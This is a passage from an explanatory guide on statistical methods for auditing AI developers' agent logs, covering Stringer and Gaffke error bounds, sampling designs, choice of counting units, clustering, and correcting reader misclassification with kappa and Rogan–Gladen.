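Stringer's bound is usually higher than it needs to be, but any method that makes no assumptions about how large an undetected error can be would still produce most of the 771,000 hours. Whatever the formula, sixty clean selections are consistent with almost 5% of the hours being fictitious. The avoidable excess comes from rounding and from the way Stringer's method adds up partial errors. Replacing the rounded factors with exact binomial limits lowers the bound to about 748,000.

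According to the National Research Council's panel, many simulations found that the Stringer bound's actual confidence level is at least as high as its stated level, and often much higher. The panel also said that nobody had satisfactorily explained the formula, even intuitively. When errors are small, the bound can greatly overestimate them, leading the auditor to reject an acceptable total and the client to pay for the extra work.

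The proven guarantees for the Stringer bound are weaker than the simulations suggest. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, report that in large samples the bound covers the true error at least as often as the stated confidence, provided that confidence is 50% or more. Below 50% it can fail. For small samples they cite a guarantee by the statistician Bickel, which holds under certain conditions: with n selections and an acceptable risk r, the coverage is at least (1 − r)ⁿ⁺¹. For 60 selections at 95% confidence, that minimum is about 4%, which is too low to be useful, so an auditor who uses the Stringer bound with 60 selections is relying mainly on the simulations.

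Pap and van Zuijlen prefer an "all or nothing" method that has a guarantee at every sample size. For a taint of 0.40, the auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the selected hour as wholly wrong if the number is 0.40 or less. Every hour is then either right or wrong, so the ordinary limits for attribute sampling apply. The drawback is that the same evidence can pass or fail the developer depending on random numbers drawn afterwards. In the example, there is a 54% chance that neither hour counts as wrong, which gives a limit of 584,000 and a pass, and a 42% chance that one does, which gives about 920,000 and a clear failure.

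Agent logs allow a more natural version of this test, because an hour has a particular place in a session, whereas a dollar has none in a customer's balance. The auditor could look only at the selected hour and check whether the agent was working or waiting. This would save a lot of reading in a 30-hour session, but the limit would vary more from sample to sample.

A better alternative for most purposes is a bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 and Vlassis and Thomas proved valid in 2026. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) gives a quick way to compute it, along with free software.

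1. Add one imaginary selection with a taint of 1 to the 60 real ones, to allow for the worst that the sample could have missed.
2. Give the 61 selections random weights that sum to 1, with every possible set of weights equally likely, and calculate the weighted average taint.
3. Find the value that 95% of such averages would not exceed. This is the upper limit on the share of hours that are wrong.

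For taints of 0.40, 0.10 and 58 zeros, the limit is 5.84%, or about 701,000 hours. That is 70,000 hours lower than the Stringer bound in the table, but still too high for the auditor to accept the total. When the sample contains no errors, Gaffke's bound equals the exact limit from attribute sampling.

In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) compared intervals built from Gaffke's bound with several others and found that Gaffke's were always the shortest. They also proved that the underlying test can be improved, but the improvements made little practical difference. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) adds that no other valid bound that ranks possible samples in the same order can improve on Gaffke's.

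The proof requires independent draws, and selecting every 200,000th hour from one random start doesn't provide them. That method made sense when auditors worked with adding machines, but a computer can just as easily draw 60 separate random hours from the running total, so an auditor of agent logs has little reason not to. If two draws land in the same session, the auditor counts that session's taint twice.

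There are other replacements for the Stringer bound. The National Research Council's panel described a multinomial bound that was considerably tighter in tests, but its true confidence level was unknown. It also required so much computation that its inventors' computer could handle no more than seven errors. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* proposes another, based on a method called empirical likelihood. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines selection by size with an AI model's predictions about which items are wrong.

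### Sessions that are longer than the log says

Monetary-unit sampling is good at finding overstatement but poor at finding understatement. A session's chance of selection depends on its recorded size, so the more it is understated, the less likely the auditor is to see it. A 100-hour session recorded as one hour has a hundredth of the chance it would have if recorded correctly, and a session recorded as zero hours cannot be selected.

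Suppose a fault in the logging software stopped recording time after six minutes whenever an agent moved its work to a background process. If this happened in 100,000 sessions that each ran for another six hours, the log would be missing 600,000 hours. Those sessions would add only 10,000 recorded hours to the list, so the chance that 60 selections included at least one of them would be about 5%. If the log instead contained 600,000 fictitious hours, the chance of selecting at least one would be about 95%.

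Understated sessions remain a problem even when they are sampled, because their taint has no fixed limit. The taint of an overstatement can't exceed 1, since a session can't be overstated by more than its recorded size, but a session with 0.1 recorded hours and a true length of 6.1 has a taint of −60. Neither the Stringer bound nor Gaffke's can handle such errors without a known limit on their size. The AICPA advises auditors concerned about understatement to consider a separate test.

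The separate test should start from a record other than the agent log, such as the job list kept by a computing cluster's scheduler. The scheduler is a program that assigns chips to jobs and records when each job starts and ends. The auditor could draw hours at random from this list and trace them to the agent log. A session that ran for 100 hours then has a chance of selection in proportion to its actual length, even if the log understates it. The auditor should also examine the zero entries separately, perhaps with a script that looks for sessions with no recorded time but many tool calls. If the developer left sessions out of the log altogether, the log also has a completeness problem.

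### Which way would a developer want the figure to be wrong?

Financial auditors have some idea whether errors are likely to overstate or understate a figure. In the studies the National Research Council's panel reviewed, errors in customers' debts were mostly overstatements, errors in inventories were split about equally between the two, and errors in what a company owed were more often understatements. Unintentional human error was the most likely cause. Nobody has a comparable history for agent logs, so an auditor has to consider who will read the figure and how they will use it.

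A developer may want to report a high total of agent-hours to customers and a low one to a regulator, possibly in the same year. An auditor who doesn't know which incentive is stronger should test for both overstatement and understatement, especially if the developer chose its counting rules after seeing the numbers.

OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would be too high if the company had overstated agents' hours or understated people's hours. An auditor who suspects exaggeration therefore has to test agent time for overstatement and human time for understatement, but a sample from the agent log can do only the first of these tests.

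When compute is reported by category, the auditor can sometimes find an understatement in one category by testing for an overstatement in another. Suppose a developer wants to look cautious and records 600,000 GPU-hours of ordinary model training as "safety research". The training category is now understated, which is hard to detect by sampling from it. But if invoices have established the overall total, the missing hours must appear in another category, in this case as an overstatement of safety research. The auditor can sample jobs from that category by size and check whether each one was really safety research.

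The purpose of the audit also determines which limit the auditor needs. A reader who wants to rely on the total needs an upper limit on the error, while someone who wants to accuse the developer of exaggerating, or make it pay something back, needs a lower limit. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) is mainly about finding a lower limit on the amount that an insurer has overpaid. In the example of 12 million hours, Gaffke's method gives a lower limit on the overstatement of only about 15,000 hours at 95% confidence. The sample was too small to rule out a 5% overstatement, and it would also provide almost no basis for an accusation.

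### When most sessions are slightly wrong

Monetary-unit sampling works best when errors are rare and some may be large. Agent logs could easily have small errors in nearly every session instead.

Suppose the software starts each session's clock early and overstates every session by 4%. The total is then 480,000 hours too high, which is tolerable. An auditor who checks 60 selections will find 60 taints of 0.04. The Stringer bound (with exact limits) and Gaffke's bound both come to about 1.04 million hours, so the auditor rejects a total that should have passed.

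Two older methods handle this case better. Both compare recorded and true sizes in a random sample of sessions.

- In difference estimation, the auditor calculates the average error per session and multiplies it by the number of sessions in the log.
- In ratio estimation, the auditor divides the true hours in the sample by the recorded hours and multiplies the reported total by the result.

Under AICPA's advice on projecting errors, the auditor should project the average difference if the error is about the same in every session, such as two extra minutes of start-up time, and the ratio if the error grows with the size of the session. In the example, the ratio is 1/1.04 if "overstated by 4%" means 4% above the true time, or 0.96 if it means 4% of the recorded time. The taints of 0.04 use the second meaning, so the auditor would estimate the true total at 11.52 million hours. The margin of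 error would be close to zero because every session in the sample shows the same ratio.

That tiny margin depends on the assumption that the unsampled sessions resemble the sampled ones. Gaffke's bound is much higher because it allows for the possibility that nearly 5% of the hours are fictitious and the sample missed them. If a script has already matched every session to a job in the scheduler's records, the auditor has good grounds to rule out that possibility, and the ratio estimate is the better tool. Without such a check, the auditor should be wary of the ratio estimate.

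When errors are rare, the confidence interval around a difference estimate misses the true error far more often than it should. The National Research Council's panel reproduced calculations by Frost and Tamura for samples with overstatement errors. The true error should exceed the upper end of a 95% interval 2.5% of the time. With 100 items in the sample and errors in 1% of the records, it exceeded that limit 49% of the time. With errors in 16% of the records, the rate was still 10%, and increasing the sample to 800 reduced it only to 4.5%. AICPA reports suggestions that an auditor needs at least 20 to 50 differences in the sample before using either method.

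Uneven usage causes a separate difficulty, which the auditor can solve by stratifying. This means dividing the sessions into groups by size and sampling each group separately. Suppose 1% of the 3.7 million sessions account for half of the 12 million hours. The 37,000 long sessions average about 162 hours each, and the rest average about 1.6. Nearly every session's recorded hours are slightly too high or too low, with a typical error of 16 hours in the long sessions and 0.2 hours in the short ones. The auditor can check 300 sessions and uses a difference estimate.

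| Sample | Long sessions checked | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 sessions drawn from the whole log | About 3 | ±675,000 hours |
| 150 from each group | 150 | ±151,000 hours |

The samples in both rows require the same amount of checking. The first couldn't test the total to within 600,000 hours, and even its stated margin would be unreliable because it would include only about three long sessions. The stratified sample is easily precise enough. The Stringer bound would not help here, since about half the errors are understatements.

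An auditor who doesn't know whether errors are rare or common can check a few dozen sessions as a trial, then choose the method before drawing the real sample. Choosing it after seeing the results would make it too easy to pick whichever method gave the more convenient answer.

### How could an auditor establish a session's true size?

Every method so far depends on knowing the true size of each sampled session. Financial auditors can often confirm an amount with somebody outside the company. In AICPA's case study of a bank's loans, the auditor writes to 281 borrowers, gets 200 replies, and finds other evidence for the remaining 81. No outside party can confirm how long an agent worked, so the auditor needs records from systems other than the one that produced the log.

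| Unit | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | Times of the requests that the agent sent to the model, from the servers that ran the model | Gaps between requests could be work or waiting |
| Tokens | A fresh count of the tokens in the stored text | The developer may not have kept all the text |
| GPU-hours | The scheduler's start and end times, and invoices from the cloud provider | An invoice usually covers a whole cluster rather than one session |

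Tokens are the easiest to check, because the auditor can run the stored text through the program that splits text into tokens and compare the count with the log. Agent-hours are harder because the answer depends on the developer's rules. The invented session R-20418, for example, took 4 hours 40 minutes of agent time, including 2 hours of waiting. If the log counts all of it, the taint is 0.43 under rules that exclude waiting and zero under rules that include it. The auditor must have the rules in writing before opening any sessions, or the developer could settle each dispute in its own favour.

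The evidence also has to be independent of the log. A dashboard that takes its times from the agent log agrees with the log even when the log is wrong. Scheduler records are better because a different program creates them, though the developer still controls both. A cloud provider's invoice is better still, because the provider has its own reasons to count correctly and the developer has reason to dispute an overcharge. The invoice can set an upper limit on the total for all sessions, though it can't confirm any single one. If the log shows more GPU-hours than the developer had available from rented and owned hardware, some of the logged hours must be wrong.

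Researchers can help explain odd log entries, but their memories are almost useless for measuring quantities such as a job's running time. A researcher may well remember that a job ran overnight, but hardly anyone will remember whether it took nine hours or eleven.

When no evidence of a session's size survives, a strict auditor counts all of its recorded time as an error, with a taint of 1. In the example, adding one such session to the two errors already found would raise the Stringer bound from 771,000 hours to about 1.1 million.

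## What should count as one item in an agent log?

An item should be the unit counted in the developer's claim. If the claim is about the share of tasks that AI leads, the item is a task, and if it is about agent-hours, the item is an hour. Units are easy to confuse in agent logs because the records are nested. A project consists of tasks, a task may take several sessions, and a session can contain hundreds of entries such as tool calls. An agent may also start subagents, which can start subagents of their own.

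### One project measured in four units

To say how much of a project AI led, an auditor needs a list of tasks and a scale for AI's part in each. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) supplies both. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI similarly broke AI research into more than sixty tasks, grouped under the six categories that OpenAI later used, and rated AI's part in each task from 0 to 5.

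| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking things up |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
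| 5, autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic's 26% is the share of its work at level 4. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share at level 3 or above is over 90%, so the result depends heavily on the cut-off.

The unit can matter nearly as much. In this invented project, a researcher and her agents test a new way of filtering training data.

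| Task | Level | Code changes | Tokens (millions) | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a method to test | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Design the experiment | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Write the filter | 4 | 18 | 9.0 | 30 |
| Build the evaluation | 3 | 16 | 3.0 | 12 |
| Monitor the training runs | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 130 |
| Analyse the results | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Decide whether to scale up | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
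| Write a report | 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **20.0** | **200** |

The share of the work that AI led depends on the unit of measurement. AI led two of the eight tasks, or 25%. Those two tasks account for 50% of the code changes, 60% of the tokens and 80% of the agent-hours. If the researcher spent 4 of her own 40 hours on them, AI led 10% of the work measured in human time.

The agent-hours figure is so high because one agent watched training runs for days. Time spent waiting for people can also inflate agent-hours. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply, so counting the whole time a session is open would give about five times its working time.

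Tokens can be spread just as unevenly across tasks. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and, according to Pistillo and colleagues, produced 130 billion tokens. That is 6,500 times as many as in the invented project, yet the work could reasonably count as a single task.

Tasks are the best of these units for judging how much of the research AI leads, since a short decision can matter more than a week of monitoring. But the number of tasks depends on how someone divides the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times. If the auditor split "write the filter" into writing, testing and speeding up the code, all at level 4, AI's share would rise from 25% to 40% (four tasks out of ten) with no change in the work. Epoch AI also made finer divisions among tasks that require research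 taste, which lowers AI's share if people still lead most of those tasks.

A single average can also hide large differences between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports how the developers of a model for mathematics and search rated their own use of AI on a similar scale from 1 to 5. Operational tasks such as running experiments reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2 and never went above 3. The developers concluded that a level for each task was more informative than one for the whole workflow.

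Pistillo and colleagues worry that averages also hide any line of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose four projects have ten tasks each, and AI leads ten tasks in all. AI's share is 25% whether those ten tasks are spread across the projects or make up the whole of one. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want developers to report levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research that AI leads throughout. An auditor checking these flags should count each project as one item. A company has far fewer projects than sessions, so the auditor may be able to check every project.

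### Fixing the unit before the draw

In the invented project, a developer that chose the unit after seeing the results could report anything from 10% to 80% without falsifying any records. The auditor should therefore have the claim in writing first, including its unit, cut-off and period. An example is "the share of research tasks completed in August that were at level 4 or above, with each task counted once".

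The choice of sampling method also depends on whether the claim is about tasks or tokens. An auditor who draws tasks can still estimate a share of tokens by weighting each task by its token count, but the estimate will be unreliable if a few tasks hold most of the tokens. An auditor who knew in advance that the claim was about tokens could have used monetary-unit sampling instead.

Even "task" is not specific enough as a unit. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic assembled its 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, then arranged them into nodes at several levels. To interpret the claim that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, a reader needs to know whether a node covering 200 of those tasks counted for more than one covering five.

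Publishing several units avoids some of the problems of choosing just one. In November, OpenAI listed agent usage and researchers' time as inputs to research, and lines of code and experiments as outputs. An auditor would have to test each measure separately, because a sample designed for one may be nearly useless for another.

### Why 1,000 entries can be worth only 64

Entries from the same session tend to be right or wrong together because they share a request, a model and often a mistake. If an agent misunderstands the request at the start, the next fifty tool calls may all be misguided, and an auditor who reads all fifty will mostly learn about that one misunderstanding.

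To measure the effect, score each entry 1 if it is a deviation and 0 if it isn't. Let σ² be the variance of one score, and let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same session. The total score of m entries from one session has a variance made up of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Now take k sessions, drawn independently, with m entries from each, so that n = km. The variance of the average score is

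k × mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (km)² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Had the auditor drawn all n entries separately from a very large log, the variance would have been σ²/n. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 sessions, 50 entries from each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 entries carry as much information as 1,000/15.7, or about 64, entries drawn independently. For an estimated share of about 26%, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points instead of 2.7.

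If the correlation ρ between entries in the same session is 0.3 and 5% of all entries are deviations, then once the auditor has found one deviation, any other entry in that session has a 33.5% chance of being one too. Reading more entries from the same sessions therefore barely helps. However many the auditor reads, each session is worth at most 1/ρ independent entries, here 3.3, so 20 sessions are worth at most about 67.

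An auditor who draws 1,000 entries separately and finds no deviations can put the upper deviation limit at 0.3%. If the entries came from 20 sessions of equal length, each session might be wholly right or wholly wrong, so the only limit that holds for any correlation within sessions is 13.9%, the same as for 20 separate items. The auditor can't estimate that correlation, ρ, from a sample with no deviations. If earlier audits had put ρ at 0.3, treating the sample as 64 separate entries would give an approximate limit of 4.6%.

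ρ depends on the test. If a classifier gives each session one category and every entry inherits it, ρ is 1 for that label, so checking a second entry from the same session adds no information. Whether a control correctly blocked a tool call probably varies more within a session, which would make ρ lower.

Sessions can also form clusters, since one researcher may give the same poor instructions all month. In its chart of agents' success rates, OpenAI left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. The minimum number of users is a sensible precaution, because 50 sessions from one person may reveal little about anybody else's. Anthropic's 15,000 tasks could also have been clustered. If each document or Slack thread had supplied ten tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 among them (both numbers are invented), the design effect would be 3.7 and the margin of error on the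 26% would be about 1.3 percentage points rather than 0.7.

### How many sessions, and how many entries from each?

Drawing every entry separately from the whole log would avoid clustering but waste the auditor's time. To judge one tool call, the auditor has to open the session, study the request and work out what the agent was doing. Judging a few more calls from the same session then takes little extra time.

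Two-stage sampling takes advantage of this. The auditor first draws sessions at random, then draws entries at random within each. If opening a session costs c₁ and reading an entry costs c₂, a session costs c₁ + mc₂ in total. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to that cost multiplied by the design effect and divided by m:

(c₁ + mc₂) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on m. One is mc₂ρ, which grows as the auditor reads more entries per session, and the other is c₁(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

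m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If opening a session takes 30 minutes, reading an entry takes one minute and ρ is 0.3, the best number of entries to read per session is √70, or about eight. The table shows what an auditor could do in 100 hours.

| Entries per session | Sessions | Entries read | Design effect | Equivalent separate entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 193 | 193 | 1.0 | 193 |
| 4 | 176 | 704 | 1.9 | 371 |
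| 8 | 157 | 1,256 | 3.1 | 405 |
| 20 | 120 | 2,400 | 6.7 | 358 |
| 50 | 75 | 3,750 | 15.7 | 239 |

Any number from four to twenty works nearly as well as eight, so the auditor needs only a rough idea of ρ, which a trial on a few dozen sessions can provide. The plan in the last row has the auditor read three times as many entries as the best plan but yields much less information, so the number of entries read is a poor measure of an audit.

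Real sessions vary greatly in length. If every session has the same chance of selection and the auditor reads eight entries from each one selected, an entry in a ten-entry session is 100 times as likely to be read as one in a 1,000-entry session. The simplest fix is to select sessions in proportion to their number of entries. If the auditor makes k selections this way and reads m entries each time, a session with M of the log's T entries is expected to be selected kM/T times, and each selection gives any one of its entries an m/M chance of being read. Every entry in the log is therefore expected to be read km/T times, regardless of the length of its session.

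### Sampling parts of the log separately

Besides session length, an auditor can stratify a log by team, model or tool. Each of the resulting groups is called a stratum.

Stratifying helps most when the groups differ in whatever the auditor is measuring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents at OpenAI had a 79% success rate when checking training runs and a 75% failure rate on complex code for inference (running finished models). If a log contained equal numbers of these two kinds of task, sampling them separately would cut the variance of the estimated overall success rate by about 29%.

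Teams can differ just as much. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median agent use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in legal. Because growth is so uneven, an auditor should measure the strata again for each audit.

The next decision is how to divide the sample. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the log. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more to strata whose results vary more. If stratum h has N_h sessions and a standard deviation of S_h, its part of a sample of n sessions is

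n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_i S_i, summing over all the strata

For a deviation rate p, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], so a stratum with a rate near 50% gets the largest sample relative to its size. In an invented example, a log contains 100,000 sessions, and the auditor can check 600 of them for misfiling.

| Session length | Sessions | Expected deviation rate | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
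| Short | 80,000 | 1% | 480 | 320 |
| Medium | 15,000 | 10% | 90 | 181 |
| Long | 5,000 | 40% | 30 | 99 |
| **Margin of error at 95% confidence** | | | **±1.5 points** | **±1.2 points** |

A simple random sample of 600 sessions would have a margin of error of about ±1.6 points, and would need around 1,100 sessions to match the Neyman plan's margin.

Neyman allocation relies on guesses about deviation rates made before the sample is drawn. If the short sessions turned out to have a deviation rate of 10% instead of 1%, the Neyman plan's margin would be ±2.8 points, wider than the proportional plan's ±2.5. An auditor with little experience of a developer's logs should probably stay close to proportional allocation and move a modest number of sessions to the strata that look troublesome.

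The auditor must also weight the results by multiplying each stratum's deviation rate by its share of the log and adding the products. In the Neyman sample, about 61 of the 600 sessions, or 10%, would be deviations, but the rate in the whole log is 4.3%. The two rates differ because of how the auditor divided the sample among the strata.

Even a few features can create too many strata. Five teams, three models, four tools and three lengths make 180 combinations, which leaves about three sessions for each. The auditor should pick the one or two features that best separate good records from bad, using fields that software recorded before the draw. A session stays in the stratum the auditor drew it from, even if the field later proves wrong.

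### Records that don't fit the unit

Sessions don't always have a clear beginning and end. A researcher may return to yesterday's session, or the software may start a new one when the old one grows too long. If the software splits a 30-hour run into ten sessions and only one contains an unauthorised action, the log has one bad session and nine clean ones instead of a single bad session. The auditor needs a rule for joining sessions that belong to the same request, with a maximum gap between them, and should apply it to the whole log before drawing a sample.

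Subagents can cause duplicates because a parent agent's record may include everything its subagents did, while each subagent also writes its own record. The duplicates inflate totals and give the same work two chances of selection. A script can remove them if every record carries its parent's serial number. Otherwise, the auditor can look up how many times each selected piece of work appears in the list and divide its weight by that number. Totals also depend on whether the published definition counts subagents. OpenAI includes them when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once, so someone who starts one agent that starts three more is running four.

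Some activity will still be in progress when a reporting period ends. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August, which comes to about 22 million agent-hours over the month. If the runs in progress at midnight on 31 August lasted ten hours on average (an invented figure), they would total 300,000 agent-hours, or 1.3% of the month's total. In a one-week report, the same runs would make up 6%. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's split of compute covered only 13 to 20 July, and a large training run can easily last longer than that.

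For totals, the auditor should split a session's hours at midnight. For classifications, it is simpler to assign the whole session to the day it started, provided the same rule applies at both ends of the period. For success rates, the auditor should also account for any long sessions still running when the developer compiles the report, because leaving them out would bias the figure towards short and probably easier tasks.

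Separating research from product work is the hardest of these problems because the boundary is partly a matter of opinion. Epoch AI's taxonomy includes keeping the systems that serve customers stable, which many companies would call product work. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Where the boundary is drawn can noticeably change a published figure. If product work took up 20% of the agent-hours behind OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 and 10% of the human hours (both percentages are invented), the ratio for research alone would be about 2.8.

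An auditor could sort sessions by team, which is quick but misclassifies a researcher's product work, or by purpose, which is more accurate but requires somebody to judge each session. Sorting by purpose would take much less work if the developer had researchers name the project when they start a session, because the auditor would then only have to check a sample of those names against the work done.

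## What if the human or AI reading the logs misclassifies them?

Misclassification can shift a reported share by several percentage points, and checking more items doesn't correct the error. Suppose AI leads 20% of a developer's tasks, and a reader correctly labels 90% of the tasks AI led and 90% of the rest. Out of every 100 tasks, the reader correctly counts 18 of the 20 that AI led and wrongly adds 8 of the other 80, so the developer reports 26%.

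These error rates are invented, but the problem is general. The formulas for sample sizes and limits treat every judgement as correct, so they don't account for misclassification. If the reader judged 15,000 tasks, the usual formula would give a margin of ±0.7 percentage points around the 26%. With 1.5 million tasks, the margin would be ±0.07 points, but the figure would still be six points too high.

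Tests for deviations have the same weakness. If a reader misses one deviation in five, 59 apparently clean entries support an upper limit of about 6.2% on the deviation rate, instead of 5%. Supporting a 5% limit then takes 74 apparently clean entries.

### Why careful readers disagree

A reader can look up how many lines of code a session changed, but has to judge which decisions mattered to say who led it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in a typical session with its coding agent, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. From the same log, a reader who thinks leading means choosing the goal would say that the person led, while one who thinks it means working out the method would say that Claude did.

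Misclassification has a larger effect when many tasks are just below the cut-off. Pistillo and colleagues put over 90% of Anthropic's work at level 3 ("collaborates") or above on Epoch AI's scale. If few tasks are at level 5, nearly two-thirds of the work is at level 3, one grade below "leads". A slightly more generous reader who moved one in ten of those tasks up a grade would raise the share graded "leads" from 26% to about 32%.

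"Safety research" is just as hard to define. A team that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Whether the team's compute counts as safety research depends on whether the rule classifies work by who did it, why they did it or what came of it.

Even experts often label the same log differently. For *LocalLSTC* (2026), two PhD-level AI researchers independently labelled 185 runs of agents that operate a computer through its screen. They used the same definitions and decision procedure but gave identical sets of labels to only 63.2% of the runs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each reply in a set of conversations, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the replies. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic and still found that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible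 interpretations.

### Written criteria, blind double reading and adjudication

A written rule for borderline cases should be in place before anybody reads the sample. To label a session "AI leads", for example, the rule might require that the agent chose the approach and that the researcher redirected it no more than once. If the log doesn't show who chose the approach, as in the invented session R-20418, the reader should mark the session "can't tell", and the auditor can then ask the researcher.

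Vague guidelines make classification harder for both people and models. In *Mind the Goal* (2025), expert reviewers and AI models labelled chatbot conversations using the same written guidelines and disagreed on at least one point in roughly 25% of them. The paper attributes this to ambiguous definitions. Disagreement was highest, at 17%, on what had caused a failure.

A trial run exposes ambiguities in the classification rule. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a list of categories for agents' actions. Two of the researchers went through 30 example sentences together to find unclear definitions, then separately coded 20 new ones. The team also kept a library of ambiguous cases, with the decision reached on each, for AI models to consult. An auditor could do the same with a few dozen sessions, then stop changing the rule and draw a new sample for the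 actual test.

In blind double reading, two people label each item without seeing each other's answers, the developer's label or the classifier's. Readers who see a label first tend to be swayed by it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own data, because its labelling form showed human labellers the AI judge's verdict. The labellers for *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) saw the automatic label only after giving their own. The auditor can also mix in decoys, which contain no failure, to identify readers who keep finding mistakes where there are none. For *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), readers looked for the decisive mistake in 40 agent runs, 10 of which had no failure.

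Suppose two readers label 1,000 tasks (another illustration).

| | Second reader: AI led | Second reader: AI didn't lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: AI led | 210 | 50 | 260 |
| First reader: AI didn't lead | 50 | 690 | 740 |
| **Total** | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

They agree on 90% of the tasks. Some of that is luck, since two people who each said "AI led" for a random 26% of tasks would agree 0.26² + 0.74² = 61.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual agreement statistic, allows for this:

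κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.900 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) = 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The adjustment for chance matters most for rare labels. If two readers each filed a random 2% of sessions under "safety research", they would agree on about 96% of sessions, but their kappa would be zero.

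Both readers in the table report a total of 26%, so anyone who compared only their totals would miss the 100 disputes. A third person, the adjudicator, decides the disputed tasks, preferably without knowing which reader chose which label. The final share could be anywhere from 21% to 31%, depending on those decisions. The auditor should publish that range beside the final figure so that people can see how much the result depends on one person's judgement. The adjudicator should also check a random selection of the 900 undisputed tasks, because two readers who share a misconception will agree on the wrong label.

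### Correcting for known error rates

An auditor who knows how often a reader or classifier errs can work backwards to the true share. Sensitivity (Se) is the proportion of tasks led by AI that the classifier labels correctly, and specificity (Sp) is the same proportion for the other tasks. If the true share is π, the apparent share p is

p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

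For the opening example, this is (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16/0.80, or 20%.

The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that grade other models' work. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a grading model with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The confidence interval around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

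In practice the auditor has to estimate the error rates from items that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of tasks the AI classifier labelled, m₁ is the number of human-checked tasks that AI truly led, and m₀ is the number of human-checked tasks that it didn't. With n = 15,000, m₁ = 200 and m₀ = 800, the margin in the example is ±2.5 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given the same 20% estimate with the same margin, so the classifier's 15,000 labels would not have improved the estimate.

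A better classifier would help. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for this correction to beat human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, however many items the classifier reads. None of the seven AI judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

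The correction fails for rare labels. If the apparent share is smaller than the false positive rate, 1 − Sp, the corrected share is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human labels from which to estimate specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an AI judge reported no defects and people confirmed 23, and no formula can recover that number from the judge's reports.

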